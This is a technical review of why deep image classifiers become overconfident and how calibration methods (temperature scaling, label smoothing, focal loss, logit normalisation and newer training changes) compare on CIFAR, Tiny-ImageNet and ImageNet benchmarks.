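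Berta and colleagues split the validation loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while refinement error continued to fall. The validation loss was lowest at an epoch in between, when neither error was at its minimum. The rise in calibration error is larger than in an ordinary run because they left out weight decay to make the effect easier to see. They also lowered the learning rate smoothly to avoid the sudden jumps that a stepped schedule produces.

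The same pattern appears when calibration is measured without bins. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) uses a smooth density estimate instead, tracks calibration error by epoch alongside loss, accuracy and refinement, and recommends it for detecting overfitting. A second experiment evaluates a VGG16, a convolutional network without shortcuts, at every tenth epoch of a 250-epoch run on CIFAR-10, averaged over four random starts. When accuracy is plotted against calibration error, more than one epoch lies on the Pareto front, so no single epoch was best on both measures. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, includes these curves in a general theory in which every proper loss has its own calibration error.

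### Confidence and expertise in a two-class model

Berta and colleagues also study a case simple enough to solve by hand. Two classes are equally common, and the measurements x of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, centred at μ for the first class and at −μ for the second. In the simplest version, the spread is 1 in every direction, and the true probability of the first class is σ(w*·x), where σ is the logistic function and w* = 2μ. A linear classifier outputs σ(w·x) with some other weight vector w.

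Two numbers describe how good w is:

- the confidence level ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, which sets how extreme the probabilities are;
- the expertise level a = w·w*/‖w‖, which is the length of w* times the cosine of the angle between w and w*.

The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it depends only on the direction of w. Refinement error also depends only on a and falls as a grows. Calibration error depends on both a and ‖w‖ and is 0 when ‖w‖ = a. When the spread differs between directions, the same results hold with lengths and angles that take the spread into account.

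Suppose w* has length 3, so the best possible classifier has an error of 6.7 percent. A vector w of length 6 at an angle of 30 degrees to w* has an expertise of 2.60 and an error of 9.7 percent. When its score w·x is 6, the classifier assigns a probability of 99.8 percent, but the true probability is 93.1 percent. If training continues until the angle is 20 degrees and the length is 10, expertise rises to 2.82 and the error falls to 7.9 percent. The classifier is then more accurate but also more overconfident, because the gap between confidence and expertise has more than doubled.

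Temperature scaling with temperature ‖w‖/a removes the calibration error completely. This temperature is 2.31 for the earlier vector and 3.55 for the later one. Scaling gives w the length a, which is less than the length of w* unless the two vectors point in the same direction, so a classifier with an imperfect direction has to be less confident than the ideal one to be calibrated.

In this model, calibration and refinement errors can reach their minimums at different times because training does not tie the length of w to its direction. Berta and colleagues then studied the case where the number of measurements per example grows in proportion to the number of examples, with a penalty λ on the weights in place of stopping time. Their formulas closely matched logistic regressions on 2,000 random examples, and the two errors had their minimums at different values of λ. In one example with a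 lowest possible error of 10 percent, choosing the λ with the lowest refinement error and then rescaling the weights cut the loss by 2 percent. In other settings the reduction reached 25 percent.

Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. If most measurements are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum at a stronger penalty, which corresponds to stopping earlier. Berta and colleagues say this matches what they see in image classifiers. If only a few measurements are informative, refinement error can reach its minimum first, and training past that point would make the classifier worse at telling the classes apart.

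### Stopping at the lowest loss after temperature scaling

The resulting rule is to fit a temperature to the validation images after every epoch, record the loss with that temperature, keep the epoch with the lowest loss, and apply temperature scaling to that network. Fitting a temperature hundreds of times takes little compute because the loss is a convex function of 1/T. Its slope crosses zero only once, and thirty bisection steps are enough to find the crossing. Fitting T and measuring the loss on the same validation images could make the loss look too low, but Berta and colleagues found that cross-validation did no better on tabular data, though they did not test this on images. They suggest that a single parameter is unlikely to overfit much.

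The tests of the rule used a ResNet-18 and a wide residual network, which has more channels per layer. Each network trained for 300 epochs with weight decay, and every run was repeated ten times. The table gives the test loss after temperature scaling, with accuracy in brackets.

| Network and dataset | Lowest validation loss | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest validation loss after temperature scaling |
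|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 (94.6%) | 0.155 (95.1%) | 0.154 (95.1%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 (73.2%) | 1.001 (73.1%) | 0.983 (73.0%) |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 (95.9%) | 0.122 (96.4%) | 0.120 (96.3%) |
| Wide network, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 (78.4%) | 0.791 (78.6%) | 0.771 (78.5%) |

The rule lowers the loss by 2 to 4 percent compared with ordinary early stopping. The difference is well outside the uncertainty of the ten runs on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the two rules have nearly the same loss.

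Stopping at the lowest validation loss lowers accuracy much less here than in the older experiments. It lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.7 points in the run of Mukhoti and colleagues. The training recipes differ in several ways, including the use of cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture. So the two-point gain that Guo and colleagues saw after the loss minimum depends on their recipe, and other recipes can almost remove the conflict between loss and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the new rule produced networks with better probabilities but the same accuracy.

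### The early network as an anchor

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, take the opposite view, that the early network has learned something worth keeping. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found the lowest validation ECE at about epoch 60, when they first cut the learning rate, by a factor of five. At epoch 40 the network was less accurate and worse calibrated, and by epoch 200 it was more accurate but its ECE had risen again. In the run of Mukhoti and colleagues, the lowest ECE also came right at the first cut, at epoch 151. The point of lowest ECE therefore seems to depend more on the learning-rate schedule than on the number of epochs trained, though neither group tested this by moving the cut.

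Xie and colleagues then divided the images into certain and uncertain groups, based on the network's confidence at epoch 60. Confidence on the certain images stayed high throughout. Under cross-entropy, average confidence on the uncertain images rose until it was nearly as high. In two-dimensional maps of the network's features, low-confidence images lay near the borders between class clusters at epoch 60, and almost none remained by epoch 200.

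Any network that fits its training set becomes more confident on its training images, and the rise in confidence is partly justified. The network later learns to classify correctly some of the images it was uncertain about at epoch 60, and an average over all of those uncertain images cannot separate these from the ones it still gets wrong.

Their method, EUA-Cal, does not stop at epoch 60. It works in four steps:

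1. Train with cross-entropy up to the chosen epoch and freeze a copy of the network.
2. Record the frozen copy's probabilities for every training image.
3. Average the frozen copy's features within each class, giving more weight to images whose correct class had a high probability. The similarity of an image's features to these averages yields a further list of probabilities for that image.
4. Train for the full number of epochs on cross-entropy plus two penalties, which grow as the current probabilities move away from the two recorded lists.

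This limits confidence because the combined loss on an image now has its minimum at finite logits. If the only penalty is the one for departing from the frozen copy's probabilities, with weight α, the loss is lowest when the probability of the correct class is (1 + αr)/(1 + α), where r is the probability that the frozen copy gave that class. With α = 0.2, in the middle of the range that Xie and colleagues recommend, this target is 0.998 for an image with r = 0.99 and 0.933 for one with r = 0.6. The target is therefore lower for images that were uncertain early on.

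To test whether the early copy matters, they also ran the method with a frozen copy from later in training, which was more accurate but less well calibrated. The table shows test ECE, with accuracy in brackets, for a ResNet-50.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.36% (94.57%) | 9.19% (76.75%) | 5.54% (64.45%) |
| With the early copy | 0.54% (94.63%) | 1.28% (77.66%) | 1.38% (65.31%) |
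| With a late copy | 2.14% (94.78%) | 6.24% (78.11%) | 3.63% (66.15%) |

The early copy reduces ECE by 75 to 86 percent with no loss of accuracy, while the late copy is much less effective. The result is strong against plain cross-entropy, but harder to judge against cross-entropy with temperature scaling, which was not one of the methods compared. After temperature scaling, the ResNet-18 networks of Berta and colleagues had an ECE of about 0.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 percent on CIFAR-100. Those are different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the figures leave little room for a large advantage over temperature scaling.

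Xie and colleagues argue that calibration methods applied after training work poorly when new images differ from the validation images. They tested their networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions, and EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most of the methods they compared it with.

### Does late training leave errors that temperature scaling cannot remove?

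Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, doubt that a single temperature can correct whatever late training does to the probabilities, as people who recommend training on and rescaling afterwards assume. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its ECE after temperature scaling got worse as training went on. They call a network less "calibratable" when this kind of correction leaves it with a larger error.

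This cannot happen in the two-class Gaussian model, because the same factor corrects every score. A real network can need different corrections for different images. If half the images need T = 1.5 and the other half T = 3, any value in between leaves the first half underconfident and the second overconfident. The ECE then stays above 0, even if the average confidence equals the accuracy.

This finding seems to contradict the one about refinement, but the measurements are different.

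| Quantity on new images | What it includes | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | All gaps between confidence and accuracy | Rises |
| Cross-entropy | Calibration error and refinement error | Often rises |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | Refinement error, plus calibration error that one temperature cannot remove | Still falls after the loss minimum (Berta and colleagues) |
| ECE after temperature scaling | Only gaps that one temperature cannot remove | Rises (Wang and Zhang) |

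The measures in the last two rows can move in opposite directions, as they did when Wang and Zhang raised the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in two networks on CIFAR-100. ECE after temperature scaling rose from 2.61 to 4.60 percent in one network and from 2.73 to 4.04 percent in the other. Cross-entropy after temperature scaling fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and from 0.96 to 0.87, and accuracy rose by about 3.5 points in both. The networks separated the classes better, which lowered cross-entropy more than their slightly worse calibration raised it.

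A small miscalibration adds little to the loss because cross-entropy is nearly flat around the true probability. If a network is right 77 percent of the time and states a confidence 4.6 points too high on every image, the mismatch adds only about 0.007 to its loss, a tenth of the improvement that stronger weight decay brought. The same 4.6 points can matter a great deal to someone who acts only on predictions above a fixed confidence, since a stated confidence of 80 percent would mean an accuracy of about 75 percent.

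ECE likewise does not measure refinement. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compares pretrained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Calibration was not much worse on CIFAR-100, but sharpness was much lower, so the overall error of the probabilities was much larger. Sharpness measures how well the outputs distinguish one image from another, and it rises as refinement error falls.

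So the claims are compatible, except possibly for one result. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Berta and colleagues, ECE after temperature scaling was lower at the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling than at the epoch with the lowest raw loss (1.6 against 1.9 percent for the ResNet-18). If their rule tends to choose later epochs, as it did in the CIFAR-10 run, this result goes against the trend that Wang and Zhang describe. Berta and colleagues do not list the chosen epochs for these runs, and neither paper plots loss and ECE after temperature scaling over the same run, which would settle the question.

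Wang and Zhang looked for the source of the remaining error inside the network. They froze the lower layers of trained networks up to different depths, trained a new linear classifier on top for 10 epochs, and applied temperature scaling to it. ECE fell through the lower and middle layers, then rose sharply in the last few. In a ResNet-18, going from layer 15 to layer 17 raised accuracy by 0.14 points and markedly increased ECE. They attribute the rise to the last layers discarding too much information about the image. As evidence, they trained small networks to reconstruct images from the features at each depth, and reconstruction became abruptly harder in the same layers.

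Progressively layer-peeled training (PLP) stops training part of the network early. It freezes the top group of layers first and then works downwards, so the top layers train for only a small part of the run while the lowest ones train to the end. For one network on CIFAR-100, ECE after temperature scaling was 2.61 percent with standard training and 0.93 percent with PLP. The loss after temperature scaling fell from 0.99 to 0.86, and accuracy rose from 73.8 to 75.5 percent. Part of that gain may come from weight decay, which was five times stronger in the PLP runs. Standard training with the stronger weight decay reached 77.3 percent accuracy, so PLP's better probabilities came with accuracy 1.8 points lower.

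PLP reduced accuracy more when Xie and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 without temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 9.19 to 4.66 percent, but accuracy fell from 76.75 to 74.60 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell from 64.45 to 60.85 percent.

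## Changes to training that limit the growth of confidence

If growing logits cause the rise in confidence, limiting their growth during training should make a network less overconfident. Researchers have tried several ways to do this. Weight decay penalises large weights, and label smoothing makes the loss on each training image lowest at a confidence below 100%. Logit normalisation makes the loss independent of the length of the logit vector, and focal loss shrinks the gradient on images that the network already classifies confidently. Xie and colleagues penalise the network for departing from an early copy of itself, which also makes the loss lowest at a confidence below 100%. Morosini and colleagues' CalMO penalises margins that change too easily.

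### Weight decay

A stronger penalty on the weights moves the minimum of the training objective to smaller weights, so it should lower the final confidence. Guo and colleagues tested this by training 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. The only other regularisation was data augmentation and batch normalisation. Accuracy was lower when weight decay was too weak or too strong. The expected calibration error (ECE) kept falling as weight decay increased well beyond the best value for accuracy. It rose slightly at the very end of the range, possibly because a penalty that strong interferes with training.

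The logit-growth argument predicts this result, but weight decay also changes the features in every layer, so the experiment does not isolate the size of the logits. The experiment also shows why weight decay rarely removes overconfidence in practice. Engineers usually tune it for accuracy, and the best value for accuracy is too weak for calibration. For example, Lin and colleagues' ResNet-50 was overconfident despite an ordinary weight decay of 0.0005. Guo and colleagues also note that the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

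### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target for an image's correct class slightly below 1 and divides the difference among the other classes. In the version Mukhoti and colleagues used, the correct class has a target of 1 − α and each of the other K − 1 classes has a target of α/(K − 1). With α = 0.05 and ten classes, the targets are 0.95 and 0.0056. The loss is the cross-entropy against these targets, −Σₖ sₖ ln pₖ, where sₖ is the target for class k and pₖ is the network's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets, which here means a confidence of 0.95 and a logit margin of ln(0.95/0.0056) ≈ ln 171 ≈ 5.14. Above that confidence, the gradient for the correct logit changes sign, so a training step on an image with confidence 0.99 lowers its correct logit.

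A margin of 5.14 was also best in the ten-class example of test loss at 95 percent accuracy, because smoothing adds 0.05 times the margin to the loss on every training image, and the errors in that example added the same term to the average test loss. A network with zero training error and smoothing of 0.05 therefore has the same best margin as a network that gets 5 percent of its images wrong.

The best amount of label smoothing should depend on the test error. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), trained a ResNet-32 on several datasets with smoothing between 0.01 and 0.09. Test ECE was lowest with smoothing of 0.01 on SVHN, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy reached 95.0, 90.5 and 64.6 percent accuracy respectively. Each of these amounts was smaller than the test error, probably because networks are less confident on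 test images than on the images they have fitted. When they varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images, the best amount fell as accuracy rose.

An amount of label smoothing fixed in advance can easily be wrong. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests of a ResNet-50, smoothing of 0.05 lowered test ECE from 4.35 to 2.96 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 17.52 to 7.81 percent on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, ECE barely changed, from 15.32 to 15.23 percent, but the best temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the smoothed network was probably about as underconfident as the ordinary one was overconfident.

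### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation removes the incentive to scale up the logits. During training, it divides the logit vector z by its length ‖z‖ and by a constant τ before softmax:

L = −ln[exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/(τ‖z‖))].

Doubling all the logits also doubles ‖z‖, so the loss stays the same. Training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector, which means changing the logits relative to one another.

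Wei and colleagues prove that the loss on an image can never fall below ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)). With ten classes and τ = 1, this floor is 0.797, which is high enough to make training difficult, so they use much smaller values of τ. For CIFAR-10 they set τ = 0.04, which gives the normalised vector a length of 25 and makes the floor practically 0. The method therefore still allows high probabilities inside the training loss, but the network cannot reach them by lengthening its raw logits.

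In a 40-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw logits had an average length of 12.80 with cross-entropy and 1.48 with logit normalisation. This is the most direct evidence for the logit-growth argument, because logit normalisation removes the benefit of scaling up the logits and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Accuracy was almost the same. A ResNet-34 reached 95.14 percent on CIFAR-10 with logit normalisation and 95.01 percent with cross-entropy.

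The network was severely underconfident, however. At test time, softmax acts on the raw logits, and with ten classes a logit vector of length 1.48 cannot give a confidence above 0.35. Test ECE was 66.95 percent, against 3.20 percent for cross-entropy. Fitting a temperature on held-out images reduced it to 0.41 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for cross-entropy with the same correction. On CIFAR-100, the corrected figures were 1.67 and 2.18 percent, respectively.

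Wei and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on the length of the logits to ordinary cross-entropy. This shortened the logits about as much as normalisation did, to 1.90, but it did so for all images alike. On photographs of house numbers, the average length was 1.74 with the penalty and 0.49 with normalisation. Large penalties sometimes prevented the network from training.

### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where researchers introduced it to stop a large number of easy examples from dominating training. Its multiplier on each image's cross-entropy is (1 − p)^γ, so the loss is

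L = −(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. With γ = 3, an image at p = 0.5 keeps an eighth of its loss and an image at p = 0.99 keeps a millionth.

Training depends on the gradient, which does not shrink by exactly the same factor because the multiplier also changes with p. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the gradient on the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient times

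g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

For γ = 3, g is 1.29 at p = 0.1, 0.385 at p = 0.5 and about 0.000004 at p = 0.99. The table compares the gradients on the correct logit in a ten-class network. A negative gradient means a training step raises the logit.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing (0.05) | Focal loss (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.85 | −1.16 |
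| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.19 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.0004 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.00002 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.00000004 |

For γ = 3, g falls below 1 when the probability of the correct class rises above about 0.25. Focal loss moves the weights more than cross-entropy does below that probability, and less above it. This explains why the last layer's weights were larger with focal loss early in the ResNet-50 runs, when many images had a low probability for the correct class, and larger with cross-entropy by epoch 250, when almost none did. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the gradient on every training image. The two losses had similar gradients at epoch 10, but focal loss had much smaller ones at epochs 100 and 200.

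Focal loss slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it, because its gradient never changes sign and the loss therefore has no finite minimum on correctly classified images. Near p = 1, g is approximately (1 + γ)(1 − p)^γ, so with γ = 3 the gradient falls as the fourth power of 1 − p. In the one-weight example with cross-entropy, each additional 9 in the confidence took about ten times as long as the one before. With focal loss, each would take about 10,000 times as long as the one before, far beyond any real training run.

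Mukhoti and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on entropy. They prove that

focal loss ≥ KL(q‖p) − γH(p),

where q is the label, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H(p) is the entropy of the network's probabilities. Lowering the right-hand side means fitting the label while keeping the probabilities spread out. With ordinary labels, only the correct class's share of the entropy, −p ln p, matters. The inequality is correct, but it is a weak explanation of what training does. With γ = 3, the right-hand side is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.63, whereas focal loss itself keeps falling all the way to 1. The shrinking gradient explains the results better.

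Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not a proper loss, so its expected value is not always lowest at the true probabilities. For the blurred pictures, 80 percent of which show cats, focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at a cat probability of about 0.59. A network that could learn the true frequencies of ambiguous images would therefore be underconfident if trained with focal loss. Focal loss works on CIFAR because the network fits a single label for each training image, and cross-entropy would make it far too confident.

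A larger γ slows the growth of the logits more, but when γ is about 7 or higher, the gradient almost vanishes at a probability of 0.5, so training stalls while predictions are still uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues chose γ = 5 for images whose correct class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: ECE after temperature scaling | CIFAR-100: test error | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: ECE after temperature scaling |
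|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.95% | 4.35% | 1.35% | 23.30% | 17.52% | 3.42% |
| Label smoothing (0.05) | 5.29% | 2.96% | 1.67% | 23.43% | 7.81% | 4.01% |
| Focal loss | 4.98% | 1.55% | 0.95% | 23.22% | 4.50% | 2.00% |

Focal loss cut ECE by about two thirds on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in test error. It changes the size of each image's gradient but not the data, network or schedule, so this is good evidence that late training on already confident images causes most of the overconfidence.

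Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random starts and again found a large reduction in ECE, from 4.36 to 1.26 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.05 to 5.53 percent on CIFAR-100. They criticise focal loss because g rises before it falls. With γ = 3, g peaks at a probability of about 0.08, so the images with the lowest probabilities receive less weight than slightly easier ones. Their alternative multiplies the cross-entropy gradient directly by a measure of how far all the probabilities are from the label. It reduced the ResNet-50's ECE to 0.74 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.59 percent on CIFAR-100. For most of the networks they trained this way, the best temperature was exactly 1.

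### Temperature scaling after training

The temperature T fitted after training estimates how many times too large the logits have become. T was between 2.1 and 2.8 for the eight networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and between 0.9 and 1.2 for the same networks trained with focal loss. In the ten-class example, T = 2.5 reduces the margin from 12.9 to 5.14 and the confidence from 0.99998 to 0.95.

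Guo and colleagues found that rescaling the logits by a single number removed most of the calibration error, which suggests that overconfidence is mainly a matter of scale. Test ECE fell from 16.53 to 1.26 percent for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48 to 1.86 percent for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each class, produced nearly equal factors. A more flexible method that fits a whole matrix overfitted the validation images and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 percent.

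Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of correct predictions along with that of wrong ones, and it assumes that new images resemble the validation images. If a network's accuracy falls on blurred or noisy pictures, a temperature fitted on clean ones is usually too low. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) measured this in *Calibration in One Go* with a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, temperature scaling reduced the cross-entropy from 0.64 to 0.38. On corrupted images, where accuracy fell from 90.5 to 74.3 percent, it reduced the cross-entropy from 2.03 to 1.19. A network trained with label smoothing had nearly the same accuracy on the corrupted images. Its loss was lower than the temperature-scaled network's on those images, at 1.03, but higher on clean ones, at 0.43.

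Temperature scaling can help even less on images from unfamiliar classes. Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well the entropy of the output separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen house-number photograph gets higher entropy than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. A ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy scored 61.7 percent before scaling and 59.7 percent after it, while the same network trained with focal loss scored 90.8 percent. The advantage of focal loss was much smaller on a wide residual network, which scored 96.8 percent with cross-entropy and 98.3 percent with focal loss. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work, but cautions that it does not make a network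 robust to unfamiliar data.

### The case for letting confidence grow

Temperature scaling is so easy to apply that a change to training should be judged by comparing networks trained with and without it after both have been temperature scaled. Wang and colleagues argue that many changes then give worse calibration than cross-entropy. They trained each ResNet-32 five times with each of four methods: cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits. They chose the strength of each alternative to cross-entropy by its ECE on the test images, which favours the alternatives before temperature scaling.

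| | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.5% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10: ECE | 6.43% | 2.72% | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10: fitted temperature | 2.51 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10: ECE after temperature scaling | 0.95% | 2.54% | 2.71% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100: accuracy | 64.6% | 63.7% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100: ECE | 19.53% | 2.27% | 8.07% | 2.34% |
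| CIFAR-100: ECE after temperature scaling | 1.35% | 1.37% | 3.92% | 2.14% |

Cross-entropy had by far the highest ECE before scaling and the lowest after it, though label smoothing nearly matched it on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues explain that the other methods destroy information about how hard each image is. They measured a training image's difficulty by the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. With cross-entropy, the largest logit varied widely between images and tended to differ between those learned early and those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed the logits into a narrow range in which easy and hard images looked alike.

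In the ten-class example, smoothing of 0.05 pushes every training image, easy or hard, towards a margin of 5.14. If the network does the same on new images, an easy image and a doubtful one may both receive a confidence near 0.95. Their average confidence can match the accuracy, so ECE is low, but no temperature can lower the confidence of the doubtful image without also lowering that of the easy one. Wang and colleagues found that even after temperature scaling, the smoothed CIFAR-10 network was overconfident on its less certain predictions.

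They then tried the opposite of focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, which gives more weight to images the network is already confident about. As expected, the resulting networks were usually more overconfident than those trained with cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, however, they had a lower ECE than the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not on SVHN.

Other groups' results support this objection for label smoothing but not for focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the losses on nine combinations of network and image dataset. After temperature scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all nine, and focal loss had a lower one in all nine, sometimes by very little. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison, focal loss was better in eight of nine. Accuracy may be one reason for the conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose focal-loss networks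 lost 2.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points on CIFAR-100, while those of Mukhoti and colleagues lost almost nothing. Wang and colleagues' fitted temperature of 0.76 on CIFAR-10 also suggests that focal loss had slowed the growth of the logits too much.

Wei and colleagues answer the objection with logit normalisation, which keeps the logits short. Unlike pushing every image towards the same confidence, this does not by itself erase the differences between easy and hard images. On CIFAR-10, the distribution of confidence across images was smoother than the sharp peak near 1 that cross-entropy produces. After temperature scaling, logit normalisation had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on both datasets.

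### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), label smoothing, focal loss and a direct entropy bonus were still the most popular changes to training for calibrating image classifiers. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue against such changes, citing negative reports on their effectiveness and objecting that they require retraining and often reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues were proposing a correction to apply after training, so they had an interest in this argument, but retraining is a real drawback for anyone who already has a trained network.

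*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) gives the most useful recent comparison, because it applies the same temperature scaling to every method and compares the results by test cross-entropy, which measures refinement as well as calibration. It covers cross-entropy training, six existing methods and a new one, NeSCal. On CIFAR, the difference in ECE between the best and worst methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling, depending on the network and dataset, and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. The table gives the test loss for five combinations of network and dataset.

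| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy, before scaling | Cross-entropy, after | Label smoothing, after | Focal loss, after | NeSCal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.207 | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.170 |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10 | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.845 | 0.794 |
| Wide network, CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.768 | 0.761 |
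| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.470 | 1.442 | 1.456 | 1.495 | 1.410 |

Label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy in every row, as Wang and colleagues would have predicted. Focal loss was clearly better than cross-entropy in one row, about equal in three and clearly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced the loss of the cross-entropy networks by only 2 to 20 percent, but it halved the loss of Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50. Horowitz and Gal saved each network at its lowest validation loss, so the logits had less time to grow too large.

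Partway through training, NeSCal uses the network's own features to find the ten training images most similar to each image. From then on, it penalises differences between the predicted probabilities of an image and its neighbours, which does not limit confidence directly. Horowitz and Gal prove that averaging the predictions of two neighbours can reduce errors that differ between them but not errors they share. Overconfidence from oversized logits is a shared error, which temperature scaling removes. The improvement that NeSCal adds after temperature scaling is therefore mostly in the part of the loss that rescaling the logits cannot reduce.

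Kalampalikis and colleagues try to train an accurate, calibrated classifier in a single run, without held-out images. Their method, COG, treats part of the network as a corrector and trains it with a lower learning rate than the rest. In the simplest version, the corrector is the last layer, and training is otherwise ordinary cross-entropy. They justify the design by describing training as a game in which the corrector moves first and the rest of the network responds. A simpler reading is that the lower rate slows changes to the layer that most easily scales the logits, but they did not test this, and the features can still grow.

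| ResNet-101, ordinary test images | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Ordinary training, temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| COG | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

COG matched temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and did much better on CIFAR-100. However, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also 5.4 points higher, and the ordinary network there was weak compared with the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 76.7 percent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COG did worse than temperature scaling, with a loss of 1.57 against 1.19 and an accuracy of 68.8 percent against 74.3 percent. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its loss was lower, at 2.88 against 3.32.

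Results on ImageNet suggest that changes to training that improve calibration in one kind of network do not reliably do so in another. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) compares several such changes with a variant of temperature scaling, applied after training, that uses each image's margin. The uncertainty-weighted gradients of Lin and colleagues reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 3.65 to 1.35 percent but raised that of a vision transformer from 5.62 to 6.29 percent. The temperature scaling variant reduced the ECE to 0.52 percent for the ResNet-50 and 0.48 percent for the vision transformer.

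## Which networks and training regimes become overconfident

Most of the overconfident networks described so far are residual networks trained from scratch on 50,000 or fewer small photographs. Smaller networks and networks trained on far more images can be much better calibrated, and some recent image classifiers are underconfident.

### Depth and width

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems, which is why Guo and colleagues were surprised by their own result twelve years later. Berta and colleagues cite the 2005 study as evidence that small fully connected networks need correcting after training. The 2005 networks were therefore probably well calibrated compared with other classifiers of the time, but not perfectly.

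Of the two networks that Guo and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100, the 5-layer one, called LeNet, behaved much as the 2005 result would suggest, and only the 110-layer ResNet was clearly overconfident. The two differ in much besides depth, so Guo and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one property at a time:

- For depth, they kept 64 filters (the pattern detectors of a convolutional layer) in each layer of a ResNet and added layers.
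- For width, they kept 14 layers and added filters.
- For batch normalisation, they trained a 6-layer convolutional network with and without it.

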